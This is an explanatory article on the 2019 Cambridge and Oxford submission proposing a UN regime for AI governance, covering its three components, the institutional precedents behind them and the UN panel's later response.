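# The 2019 Cambridge and Oxford Proposal to the UN for International AI Governance

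## The UN panel on digital cooperation and its call for advice, 2018 to early 2019

In February 2019 seven researchers from Cambridge and Oxford published advice for a United Nations (UN) panel on how the world should govern artificial intelligence (AI). *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, by Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, asked for a dedicated regime under the UN and offered three components for it: a coordinator of international AI law, an intergovernmental scientific panel and a UN research organisation. The submission is a few pages long and offers options rather than a blueprint for one institution. It is still of interest because the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, more than six years later, although that panel differs somewhat from the one the researchers requested.

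### The High-level Panel

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation on 12 July 2018. Melinda Gates of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and Jack Ma of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba co-chaired it. Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Launches High-Level Panel On Digital Cooperation* (2018) lists the full membership. The other eighteen members included several government ministers, Google's Vinton Cerf, the economist Jean Tirole and the head of the civil-society alliance CIVICUS. All twenty served in a personal capacity, so nothing they agreed would bind a government or a company.

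The panel's terms of reference covered digital technology as a whole, from mobile banking to cross-border data flows, with AI as one item. They are on the website of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy. The panel had nine months to find good practices and gaps in digital cooperation and to recommend "effective, inclusive, accountable systems" for it. It also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures and the prerogatives of states, engineers and industry, two duties that mattered to anyone who wanted a new institution.

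A small secretariat in New York and Geneva did the daily work under two executive directors, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill and Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in internet diplomacy. Gill called the budget "modest" in UN News' *UN chief pushes for greater benefits from new technology*. The Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists eight governments, including China, Norway and Switzerland, and a handful of foundations that gave money or help in kind.

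When asked at an online town hall on 1 October 2018 what the panel would propose, its secretariat said the panel was not looking to set up new bodies on digital issues and did not intend to take up treaties on matters such as trade, cybersecurity or human rights (Ermert, 2018, *UN Panel Starts Consultations On Digital Cooperation*). Four months later, the seven researchers nonetheless suggested a regime that could take the form of a new UN agency. The terms of reference left room for this, since they asked for "systems" of cooperation, and the town hall answers were not binding.

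### The call for contributions

The panel opened a public call for written advice on 8 October 2018 and closed it on 31 January 2019. According to the notice in FAO's *'Call for Contributions' by the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018), it wanted concrete examples and no more than 1,000 words per question. The nine questions fell into three groups. The first covered which values people should share when they work on digital issues, which principles should guide them, and how to build both into what governments and companies already do. The second covered methods. The panel asked respondents to describe the mechanisms they knew and where these fell short, name the groups left out, and suggest new mechanisms for "multistakeholder" cooperation, in which companies, civil society and experts take part in decisions alongside governments. The third covered challenges, successes and forms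 of cooperation in seven areas, including data, human rights online and digital trust. AI was not one of the seven areas, but the researchers raised it, arguing that the success of digital cooperation would depend on it.

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil-society groups, quoted the panel's questions in full in its reply. APC (2018) told the panel that coordination does not have to mean centralisation, and that the spread of digital governance across many places was a strength. It wrote that some governments wanted a new UN agency or a global cybersecurity treaty, that others opposed any new mechanism, and that civil society had reason to fear anything that would consolidate state control. APC preferred to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum. The panel received this argument against a central body before the Cambridge and Oxford text appeared.

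The panel counted 167 stakeholders that had sent written submissions when the call closed, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *The Panel's Engagement*. It also counted about 1,200 core participants in its wider consultations and acknowledged that they skewed male and Western. North America and Europe accounted for 39% of them, sub-Saharan Africa for 13%, and Latin America and the Caribbean for 8%.

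It is unclear whether the 167 include the submission, because both of its recorded dates fall after the deadline. The University of Copenhagen's record of *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019) gives 1 February 2019, and CSER's page for *A Proposal for International AI Governance* (2019) gives 26 February. These are publication dates, however, and the authors may well have sent the text earlier. University databases often show the first of the month when somebody has entered only the month, so the publication date can safely be given only as February 2019. CSER's page also omits Zoe Cremer, whom the text itself and the Copenhagen record both list as an author.

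A reply sent by the late January deadline would still have come late in the process. The first synthesis for panel members included only contributions that arrived by 30 November. The panel met in Geneva in January and planned to start writing there. By the spring it was testing draft recommendations with people outside the panel.

### The authors

Four of the seven worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which studies dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Luke Kemp, the first author, had previously researched climate treaties. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's executive director and had written on rivalry between states over AI. Haydn Belfield handled much of the centre's work with policymakers, and Cremer studied progress in AI research and experts' disputes about its limits.

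The other three belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on long-run risks and closed in 2024. Peter Cihon studied technical standards as a tool for governing AI. Matthijs Maas worked on international law and military AI, and Jade Leung studied how governments and firms had handled earlier strategic technologies.

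People who study existential risk put long-term dangers on the proposal's list of problems, and treaty experts supplied the precedents.

### AI governance in early 2019

No intergovernmental organisation dealt solely with AI, but some bodies that states had founded for other purposes did related work. The International Maritime Organization was looking at autonomous ships, and the parties to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic were adapting it to self-driving cars. The Council of Europe had conventions on cybercrime and on the automatic processing of personal data. A year later, three of the seven authors surveyed this work in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), adding the International Labour Organization, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the civil aviation and standards organisations to the list. They doubted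 that these efforts would together produce results, because many of the bodies had different members, lacked means of enforcement, and had never had AI in their remit.

Talks on autonomous weapons had gone furthest towards law, but they had stalled. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, set up a group of government experts in 2016. The group met for two weeks in 2018, chaired by Gill, the ambassador who also ran the High-level Panel's secretariat, and could adopt its report only by consensus. At the April meeting France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a ban. China said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not on their development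 or production. The group agreed on little. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*, the experts reaffirmed that the existing laws of war apply and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. This was discouraging for a proposal meant to "fill critical gaps" with new agreements. Four of the five states that rejected negotiations (all but Israel) hold permanent seats on the Security Council, and China, which holds the fifth, had attached a large exception to its support.

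UN officials were drafting a common AI strategy. The Chief Executives Board, where the heads of UN organisations meet, had taken up AI in November 2017. Its programme committee saw an interim draft in October 2018 and approved the final text in April 2019, so the strategy was unfinished when the submission came out. The seven authors welcomed the strategy and wanted it strengthened. The adopted version, the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019), is a narrow internal plan that regulates nothing and aims to help developing countries build up infrastructure, data and skills, with the ITU in the lead.

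Statements of principle were more common. Kemp and colleagues counted over a dozen sets from governments, researchers, standards bodies and companies. Two well-known examples are the Asilomar Principles of 2017 and the Montreal Declaration of 2018. Most of the sets overlap on the common good, avoiding harm, fairness, privacy and autonomy, and none is binding on states.

Justin Trudeau of Canada and Emmanuel Macron of France announced an International Panel on AI on 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit, and its mandate followed in December, as the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) records. The Prime Minister of Canada's office said the panel would become "a global point of reference" for research results and best practices on AI. In February 2019 it existed only as a mandate, and it later ran into difficulties.

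### An earlier proposal for an AI organisation

Others had called for an international body for AI before the seven did. In *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, Chidambaram (2017) called for a single regulator for all applications. Olivia Erdélyi of the University of Siegen and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith of the University of Kentucky developed a fuller plan in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization and focused mainly on how formal it should be.

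They started from the premise that national AI laws affect other countries and will clash if governments write them separately. They then compared hard law with soft law. Hard law consists of precise, binding rules that a third party interprets, while soft law lacks one or more of those features. Hard law makes promises credible and saves costs once the problems have become routine. Soft law is quicker to agree on and easier to change, and it requires states to give up less control.

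The comparison gave them reasons to favour both a formal and an informal organisation for AI. Violations would be hard to detect and the temptation to cheat would be high, which in the long run favours an organisation with binding powers and enforcement. But they wanted it to begin informally, with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards, because states were unlikely to hand over authority on matters close to national security and nobody yet knew which problems needed rules. It could perhaps become more binding over time, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had grown into the World Trade Organization (WTO).

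Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted to act before states adopted diverging policies that would be hard to undo, but their proposal is weakest in this period because a body without binding powers cannot stop a state from adopting such a policy. They were relying on shared guidelines to come first and be attractive enough for states to follow. They left open whether states would later move to something firmer.

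### Regimes and their legal forms

In international relations, a regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures by which states govern one issue, together with the organisations, if any, that run them. Cihon and colleagues call governance centralised when a single umbrella body has authority over an issue, and fragmented when a patchwork of institutions covers it with differing scope, membership and often rules. On the spectrum between the two, trade is near the centralised end because of the WTO, while environmental policy, with its hundreds of separate agreements, is well towards the fragmented end.

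Kemp and colleagues listed three legal relationships a central AI body could have with the UN and gave an example of each, but did not choose between them.

States create a specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), by negotiating and ratifying a treaty that serves as its constitution. The agency then concludes an agreement with the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter. It has its own member states, governing assembly and budget, which members fund through compulsory dues and voluntary contributions. The UN can coordinate with such an agency but cannot give it orders. For example, the International Monetary Fund, also a specialised agency, opted out of endorsing the UN-wide AI strategy, citing its specific legal status.

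A related organisation has looser ties to the UN than a specialised agency does. The WTO, for example, also has a founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement of 1994, but it works with the UN under an exchange of letters rather than the kind of agreement that the Charter describes for specialised agencies. Its members pay according to their share of world trade, and it does not have to report to the General Assembly.

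The General Assembly can create a subsidiary body by a vote, without a treaty that national parliaments would have to ratify. It set up the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) that way in December 1972, six months after the Stockholm conference on the environment. UNEP gets a small share of the UN's regular budget and depends on voluntary contributions for most of the rest of its funding. The General Assembly elects UNEP's head and can change its mandate by another vote.

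The difference in speed can be large. Cihon and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The WHO's constitution took effect faster, less than two years after its signing in 1946, but the WHO did not have to regulate a technology in which a few states held most of the stakes. Cihon and colleagues expected this concentration of stakes to slow negotiations over AI.

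The slower route can give an institution more authority. The WTO's rules are so authoritative that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. UNEP lacks comparable authority, and the many environmental treaties have no duty to defer to it when they overlap. States can also create a body by the quicker route and convert it later. The General Assembly created the UN Industrial Development Organization by resolution in 1966, and it became a specialised agency with its own constitution in 1985.

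## What the submission of February 2019 proposed

Kemp and colleagues devoted most of their short submission to the problems a regime for AI would face and the work its parts would do.

### The problems

The seven authors called AI dual-use, meaning that the same techniques can do good or harm. They expected it to improve transport, medicine, renewable energy and living standards. They also feared lost jobs, unpredictable weapons, stronger totalitarian states and a destabilised balance between countries.

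Kemp and colleagues sorted the dangers by date. Eight already existed or would arrive within five years, that is, by early 2024:

- keeping effective human oversight of AI in weapons, decision support and infrastructure
- algorithmic bias and justice
- algorithmic transparency
- cybercrime that uses AI
- cyberwarfare that uses AI
- the safety and regulation of autonomous vehicles
- privacy and surveillance
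- computational propaganda

The submission also listed three long-term risks. Widespread loss of jobs could deepen inequality and cause unrest within and between countries. Military AI could upset the balance of forces, or make that balance so hard to judge that a state starts a war by miscalculation. The third risk was high-level machine intelligence, which the submission defined as AI that, without help, matches the average person on most tests of cognitive skill and most economically important tasks. According to the submission, such a system could do catastrophic damage by accident or through deliberate misuse if it did not share the values of wider society.

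That definition is fairly easy to meet. A year later, three of the seven used a much stricter one, which Cihon and colleagues took from earlier work. It requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could meet the first definition long before the second, so negotiators who put the term in a treaty would have to decide which one they meant.

The submission proposed that governments deal with the immediate and long-term problems together, for two reasons. Decisions about today's systems shape which policies and technologies are available later, and the long-term effects could be far larger than any others. The second reason alone would favour putting the long-term dangers first, so the case for a joint approach depends on the first reason. Military AI fits that case best because it is on both lists. If states agree now on how much control humans must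 keep over weapons, they also limit how far automation can later unsettle the balance of forces. The link is harder to see for autonomous vehicles, and the submission did not explain it.

The calm tone about machine intelligence was typical of such documents. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment on Kemp and colleagues' text, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that the submissions he worked on mostly summarised published research and made uncontroversial recommendations, and occasionally also gently kept a topic open for discussion. On advanced AI, the aim was more to counter the view that safety research is nonsense than to prompt action.

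### Principles

Kemp and colleagues asked the High-level Panel to compile and categorise existing AI principles in its report, and then to examine where they conflict. Fairness and privacy, for example, can conflict when an auditor needs to know people's ethnicity to check whether a system treats ethnic groups equally. Most existing sets of principles endorse both values, which gives the auditor little help in choosing between them. Kemp and colleagues hoped that work on such tensions would produce usable rules and prepare for negotiations to put AI principles into law.

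The submission also suggested borrowing from older fields. Under the "polluter pays" principle in environmental law, whoever causes harm to others pays for the damage and for managing it. Applied to AI, this could make a company pay for the harm its system does to people who never chose to use it. The submission did not say who the polluter would be. With AI that is often disputed, since one firm may develop a model, another may build it into a product, and a third may misuse the product.

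The submission took four values from bioethics: autonomy, beneficence (using AI for the common good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm and violations of human rights) and justice. It recognized that some areas would need their own standards and recommended that these reinforce rather than contradict each other.

### The regime and its four objectives

The submission called for a "dedicated, legitimate and well-resourced regime", which could legally be a specialised agency, a related organisation or a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. Whatever its form, the regime was meant to meet four objectives.

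The submission's first proposal was to coordinate the work on AI under existing treaties and organisations. The second, comprehensive coverage, was to fill gaps in international governance, and the submission named AI-enabled surveillance, cyberwarfare and the use of AI in decision-making. The third, cooperation over competition, called for joint projects between AI groups for the public good. The fourth, collective benefit, covered responsible development and an equitable distribution of what AI produces.

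The submission then offered the UN panel three components as options. A coordinator of AI law would serve the first two objectives, a research organisation would serve the other two, and a scientific panel would inform both bodies. Equitable distribution gets the least support, because the research organisation could share what it built itself, but no component would redistribute the gains of private companies, which did most of the leading AI research.

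### A coordinator of international AI law

The coordinator would align existing rules on AI and help states start new treaties on neglected issues. The submission modelled it on the UN Environment Programme, which it said had synchronised environmental agreements and helped bring about others, including the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer.

UNEP took ten years to get that convention. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in fridges and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. UNEP's Governing Council backed a programme on the risk in April 1975. Delegates then adopted a plan for research and monitoring, in 1976 according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*. UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up a committee to assess the damage periodically. Estimates of ozone loss varied widely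 from year to year, which some people used to cast doubt on the hypothesis. Governments first discussed cutting the chemicals in 1981, according to *Vienna Convention*, by Turkey's Directorate of Climate Change. The final act, UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), records that UNEP's executive director convened the conference under a Governing Council decision of May 1984 and invited all states. Twenty signed in March 1985, and most were slow to ratify.

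The convention committed its parties to research, monitoring, exchange of information and "appropriate measures". The Montreal Protocol added limits on CFCs two years later. UNEP could not order states to act, but it kept scientists and officials meeting until governments were ready to negotiate, and it got governments to agree in principle before the science was settled. This is a good precedent for AI, where experts also disagree about what is coming. The pace is less encouraging, since ten years is twice what Kemp and colleagues counted as near-term.

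UNEP did less well at synchronising agreements. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2014) found that, despite its original mandate, UNEP was "not an authoritative body" for ensuring that environmental treaties work together. An AI coordinator with the same powers would probably have the same trouble with the maritime, road traffic and European rules listed in the submission.

The submission's other model was the WTO, for an umbrella body that could bring new AI institutions together. The WTO describes its founding treaty as an "umbrella agreement", and the negotiations that created the organization produced about 60 agreements, annexes, decisions and understandings. The states that signed the treaty made the earlier trade agreements integral parts of it, as the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains.

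Trade negotiators had worked for decades within one framework, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and could fold its rules into the new World Trade Organization. AI negotiators would lack that advantage, because the rules that touch on AI belong to separate bodies with different members, and each body would have to consent to being placed under an umbrella. Placing only new institutions under one, as Kemp and colleagues suggested, would be easier but would leave the existing rules divided among those bodies.

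### An Intergovernmental Panel on AI

Kemp and colleagues saw a "dire need" to measure and forecast the progress and effects of AI, and proposed an Intergovernmental Panel on AI to do this. The panel could examine what future systems might be able to do across cognitive and economic tasks, review how organisations use algorithms to make decisions, analyse new techniques and study effects on areas such as employment. It would publish an assessment every three years and quicker reports on urgent issues.

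The submission did not mention the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the panel it proposed has a similar name and task. Maas, one of the submission's seven authors, later reviewed proposals for AI bodies with José Jaime Villalobos in *International AI Institutions*. They grouped the proposed panel with the IPCC, among bodies that establish scientific consensus and leave governments to decide what to do. The IPCC has published its main assessments five to eight years apart, so a three-year cycle would be quick by comparison. It would still be slow for AI, and much would depend on the special reports.

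The authors welcomed the Canadian–French panel as a starting point. If it succeeded, they wanted it to become "truly intergovernmental" and to take up missing issues such as weapons control. The mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada's office provided for reports at members' request, with no fixed cycle. Its sample themes included privacy, trust and the future of work, but not weapons. The Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) later set out a draft structure. The steering committee would include states, industry, scientists and civil society, and participating countries would commit to consider and advance the panel's conclusions.

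Turning this into an intergovernmental body would give more states a stake in the findings. It could also give them more influence over the wording. The submission does not specify whether governments would approve the reports or choose the experts.

Access to information is a harder problem. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, but the companies that build AI systems own much of the evidence about them. *International AI Institutions* reports this objection from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who had proposed a similar panel for information technology. Kemp and colleagues acknowledged that the way the panel "draws on expertise and accesses information needs careful design", but did not propose a design. Without a right to request data, the panel would depend on published research and what companies chose to share.

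### A UN AI Research Organisation

UNAIRO, the UN AI Research Organisation, would use pooled government money to build AI itself. Its main task would be to develop technology in the public interest, including tools to help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health and the environment that UN members adopted in 2015. The submission linked this work to the Secretary-General's 2018 strategy on new technologies, which had called for it. As a secondary goal, UNAIRO could do basic research on improving AI techniques in the safest and most careful environment possible. The hope was that it would draw talented researchers away from competition and into cooperation.

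UNAIRO is the least developed of the three components, and the submission named no existing organisation as a model for it. Nor did the submission specify what would make a research environment safe, who would own the results or whether UNAIRO would publish them. Publication matters because, as the submission itself noted, AI is dual-use. If UNAIRO published a better technique for reading medical scans, a weapons developer could adapt it to pick out targets. Basic research would also advance the capabilities behind the submission's long-term concerns. The reasoning may have been that this work is better done in a careful public laboratory than in a race between companies. That argument holds only if UNAIRO attracts people who would otherwise be in the race, and it would have to compete with companies on salaries and computing power to do so.

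### Four qualities and a vote for non-states

Kemp and colleagues wanted the regime to involve many stakeholders (inclusive), look ahead to fast progress (anticipatory), adapt as the technology and its uses change (responsive) and critically review its own principles (reflexive). They took the four terms from Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's 2013 framework for responsible innovation.

The proposed Intergovernmental Panel on AI would be responsible for anticipation. For responsiveness, the submission proposed reviewing and updating the AI principles every three years. By the submission's own definitions, this review belongs under reflexivity, for which it proposed no other mechanism. The scientific assessments would also come every three years, and it would make sense to schedule each review after an assessment, although the submission did not connect the two.

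To promote inclusiveness, the submission recommended the voting system of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) gives each member state four delegates at the yearly conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. The government nominates the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations on each side. If it names only one of the two, that delegate may speak but not vote, so a government cannot give employers a vote while leaving out workers.

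The ILO has 187 member states, according to EZA's *114th ILO Conference adopts Convention on platform work* (2026). A full conference would therefore have 748 votes:

| Group | Delegates per state | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 2 | 374 | 50% |
| Employers | 1 | 187 | 25% |
| Workers | 1 | 187 | 25% |

A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, which is 499 if everyone votes for or against. Even if all the governments agreed, they would be 125 votes short. With either the employers or the workers, they would have 561 votes and could pass it. Blocking a convention takes 250 votes, so neither the employers nor the workers could do it alone, but either group could with 63 government delegates.

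In practice, fewer delegates vote. On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted Convention 193, on work for digital platforms such as delivery apps, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Governments, employers and workers all voted, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Governments hold at most 374 votes, so at least 32 of the votes in favour came from employer or worker delegates. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists the United States and New Zealand among the countries that voted against. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, so the United States can stay out, as it could with an AI treaty adopted in the same way.

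Kemp and colleagues described the holders of non-state votes in an AI body only as "other critical stakeholder group representatives". The ILO's founders had an easier task because employers and workers already had national organisations that could choose delegates. AI companies could form such organisations, but there is no equivalent for people denied loans by algorithms or tracked by police cameras. The ILO also gives each country the same number of delegates, which would be awkward for AI. Most leading developers are based in a few countries, so most company delegates would come from businesses that buy AI rather than make it.

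### An illustration: AI-enabled surveillance

Surveillance is one of the gaps the proposed regime was meant to fill. The submission contains no worked example, so the following is an illustration of how the regime's components might handle surveillance.

The proposed Intergovernmental Panel on AI would first establish the facts. It could record which governments and employers use face recognition or automated monitoring, how often the systems make mistakes and for whom, and which firms export them. If a new technique suddenly made tracking much cheaper, the panel could issue a special report without waiting for its next three-yearly assessment.

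The coordinator would compare these findings with existing law. The Council of Europe's convention on automatic processing protects personal data, but only in the states that have joined it. A coordinator working today would also find Convention 193, which requires companies to tell platform workers about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them. Human Rights Watch notes that workers can request a written explanation and a review of serious decisions against them, such as an account suspension. Those rules would not help someone whom the police follow through a city. The coordinator could invite states to negotiate on police and intelligence use, perhaps beginning, as UNEP did, with a treaty on research and information exchange and leaving limits for later.

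UNAIRO could build alternatives, such as software that counts people in a station without identifying them, or tools that let a regulator test a face recognition system for bias. Cities that only wanted to manage crowds would then have less reason to buy a system that tracks individuals.

The plan would run into trouble when states had to accept limits. Ozone loss threatened every country, including those that made CFCs, so each had something to gain from a treaty. But a government that surveils its opponents benefits from doing so, while its own citizens bear the harm. It could decline to ratify, and none of the three components would then have any power over it.

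### What the authors left out

The submission called for a "well-resourced" regime and a pool of government money for UNAIRO, but it did not specify amounts or which states would pay. The cost would vary greatly, since a coordinator needs an office and some lawyers, while a laboratory doing basic research on AI needs expensive computers and staff.

The submission did not propose any means of enforcement. It mentions enforcement only once, in a remark that AI systems might help to monitor and enforce international law. It cites the WTO as an example of a legal form and as an umbrella body, but does not mention the WTO's system for settling disputes between its members. It also does not provide for inspection, so nobody would have the right to enter a data centre or examine a model. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos treat enforcement as a separate type of institution,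 with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the usual example, and list the 2019 coordinator under policy coordination.

Kemp and colleagues also proposed no route to agreement among the major powers, which is probably their most serious omission. They warned that AI could upset the military balance, but they named neither the United States nor China and did not explain why a country that was ahead would accept common rules. UNAIRO offers shared technology, which is worth least to the countries that already have the best. Three contributors to the submission took up this problem a year later, when Cihon and colleagues wrote that the powerful states leading in AI might be the most averse to global regulation.

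The submission left the High-level Panel to choose among its options, some of which were more compatible than others. The ILO's constitution gives votes to employers and workers, which suggests that an AI body with similar voting would need a founding treaty. The General Assembly could set up a coordinator like UNEP much faster, but only states would normally vote in it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's comments on the forum help explain why the text leaves so much open. He called public calls for evidence "noisy processes" and thought them a poor way to influence policy on controversial matters or in very concrete ways. He believed a good submission made an organisation known as a trustworthy source, so officials could then justify spending time with it on more detailed and more controversial proposals.

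## How the UN panel and other researchers responded, from June 2019

The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, to the Secretary-General in June 2019, four months after the submission came out. The report did not call for an AI agency, a scientific panel on AI or a research organisation.

### The panel's report

The panel's main complaint was that mechanisms for digital cooperation overlapped. The UN had counted 680 of them in 2014, and by 2019 there were more than a thousand. Many technical ones worked well, but the panel thought the world was handling the social and economic effects of technology badly. One body might treat data as a matter of technical standards, another as trade and a third as human rights. With no simple entry point, small firms and developing countries struggled to make their views heard.

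Kemp and colleagues had made a similar complaint about AI and concluded that states needed a central regime, but the panel preferred loose coordination. Its principles for digital cooperation include "polycentric" decision-making, spread across specialised centres, and a balance of power "without centralised top-down control".

The panel also agreed with the submission that policymakers lacked good evidence. It gave the example of forecasts for the AI market in 2025, which ranged from $60 billion to $17 trillion. The source it cited for the higher figure has $169.4 billion in its title, so the panel probably misplaced a decimal point and overstated that figure about a hundredfold.

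The panel made one main recommendation on AI itself, numbered 3C. It said designers should build autonomous systems so that people can explain the systems' decisions and answer for their use. It also said that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines, and that audits and certification schemes should check the systems against engineering and ethical standards. The panel did not say who would carry out the audits. The recommendation covers two of the submission's near-term problems, human oversight and transparency. The submission had also asked the panel to categorise existing AI principles and examine where they conflict. The panel instead listed nine values of its own and cited several existing sets of principles in a note, including the Asilomar Principles and the Montreal Declaration.

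The members could not agree on one design for global cooperation, and some would rather have strengthened existing agencies. They offered three options for further consultation:

- An enlarged Internet Governance Forum would gain a policy incubator and an observatory with a help desk. The incubator would check whether existing rules covered a reported gap and, if they did not, gather a group to draft proposals for governments.
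- Distributed co-governance would extend the way engineers agree on internet standards. Governments, firms and civil society would form networks around single issues and publish voluntary norms, which states could turn into law or ignore.
- A digital commons would borrow from the treaties on space and the sea. Lead organisations would run separate tracks, for example on AI in health and agriculture, and report to a yearly meeting with a small UN secretariat.

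Parts of the panel's three options resemble the submission's components. The incubator would do some of the coordinator's work on neglected issues, and the observatory would track trends, as the proposed Intergovernmental Panel on AI was meant to do. But the observatory would cover all digital policy and had no mandate to forecast AI capabilities. UNAIRO would have built AI, which nothing in the three options would do, although the panel recommended a platform for sharing software and data for development. None of the options would produce binding rules, and in all of them the UN would only convene and lightly coordinate.

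### Whether the submission had any effect

There is no evidence that the submission influenced the report. The report's annexes and notes don't mention the submission, CSER or FHI, although the panel credited other written contributions by name, including those of Microsoft and the Latin American group Derechos Digitales. The notes cite a paper on governing AI by the ethicist Wendell Wallach, but only on who is responsible for an autonomous system's decisions. The shared concern about autonomous weapons proves little, because Guterres had called for a ban on them in November 2018, before the submission existed.

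In 2019 a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether CSER had evidence that its advice to such panels mattered. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied below the text of Kemp and colleagues' submission that it was too recent to have shown much effect. He offered some signs that this and earlier submissions had been well received, but wrote that it was hard to separate the effect of a submission from that of the Cambridge and Oxford names, the centre's academic record, or meetings with officials that would have happened anyway.

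### Three of the authors test the case for centralisation

The most thorough response came from Cihon, Maas and Kemp, who had all worked on the submission. In their February 2020 paper, they cited it as a call for "specialised, centralised intergovernmental agencies". This is rather stronger than the original, which offered options and left the legal form open. They then examined whether the history of other international regimes supported centralising AI governance, and found two considerations in favour, two against, and two that depend on the design.

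**Political power** is a reason to favour a central body. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Nobody had the authority to settle the conflict with climate policy, and states took almost three decades to agree on an amendment. The WTO, by contrast, made equal treatment of all members a basic rule of trade. It was also powerful enough to deter environmental negotiators from using trade measures, but this deprived environmental treaties of a useful tool, so a central body's power does not always lead to good results.

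The submission only partly addresses this point. A coordinator like UNEP would lack such authority, but an umbrella body like the WTO could have it if states agreed to create one. The three authors also thought a central institution could act on forecasts sooner, which fits the plan for an Intergovernmental Panel on AI.

Efficiency and participation also favour centralisation. Hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings, reports and secretariats, and poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to follow them all. The same was starting to happen with AI, and each organisation also had to hire its own machine learning experts, who were scarce. This is the submission's strongest argument. A single regime would mean fewer meetings, and voting rights would give the non-state groups that attended some influence, although they would still need funding to travel.

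The first argument against a central body is that it would be slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. The comparison is a little unfair, because the later round also created the WTO and produced dozens of other agreements. Both rounds also took place within the same trade regime, so they are better evidence of the effects of more parties and a larger agenda than of centralisation. The worry still applies to AI, because a universal body would have even more members and companies could establish their own practices while governments negotiated.

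The authors used "brittleness" to mean that a central institution may fail to adapt or may fall under the influence of those it should regulate. They cited accusations that companies had undue influence on the WHO during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A single institution gives lobbyists one target, though powerful lobbies can also afford to attend every meeting of a fragmented system. A public failure could discredit later, better proposals. The authors suggested renegotiating periodically, expanding the institution in modules, and including clauses that make rules expire unless members renew them.

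The submission has some protection against this. Its principles would come up for review every three years, the scientific panel could issue special reports, and states could set up the three components separately, so that one could fail without the others failing. A subsidiary body of the General Assembly would also be quick to create. But Kemp and colleagues had recommended the ILO's voting system, and those who gain votes at the start are unlikely to give them up later. The 2020 paper uses the ILO's trouble in reforming its participation and rule-making in the 1990s as an example of an institution that is hard to change.

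The second consideration against centralisation is the trade-off between **breadth and depth**. Agreements seldom have both many members and demanding rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected the US Senate to reject a binding treaty, so they settled for pledges that countries review together, with few legal obligations. This allowed the president to bring the United States in without Senate approval. Every other country got a weaker agreement, and the United States later withdrew anyway.

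The submission called for comprehensive coverage under the UN but did not address this choice or specify what states would have to accept in return. Its coordinator could still use the remedy the three authors discussed, splitting a subject into several smaller treaties. For autonomous weapons, separate treaties might cover testing standards, liability and limits on use. A powerful state could then join one or two even if it refused the rest.

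**Forum shopping** means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired result. Rich countries moved intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines also changed forums, leaving the slow talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and working with sympathetic states to obtain the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the mines. The authors therefore did not treat forum shopping as simply good or bad. They noted that leading AI firms had joined the OECD's expert group but seemed less interested in UN meetings. The submission would not have prevented forum shopping, because it would not have required any state or company to use the new regime.

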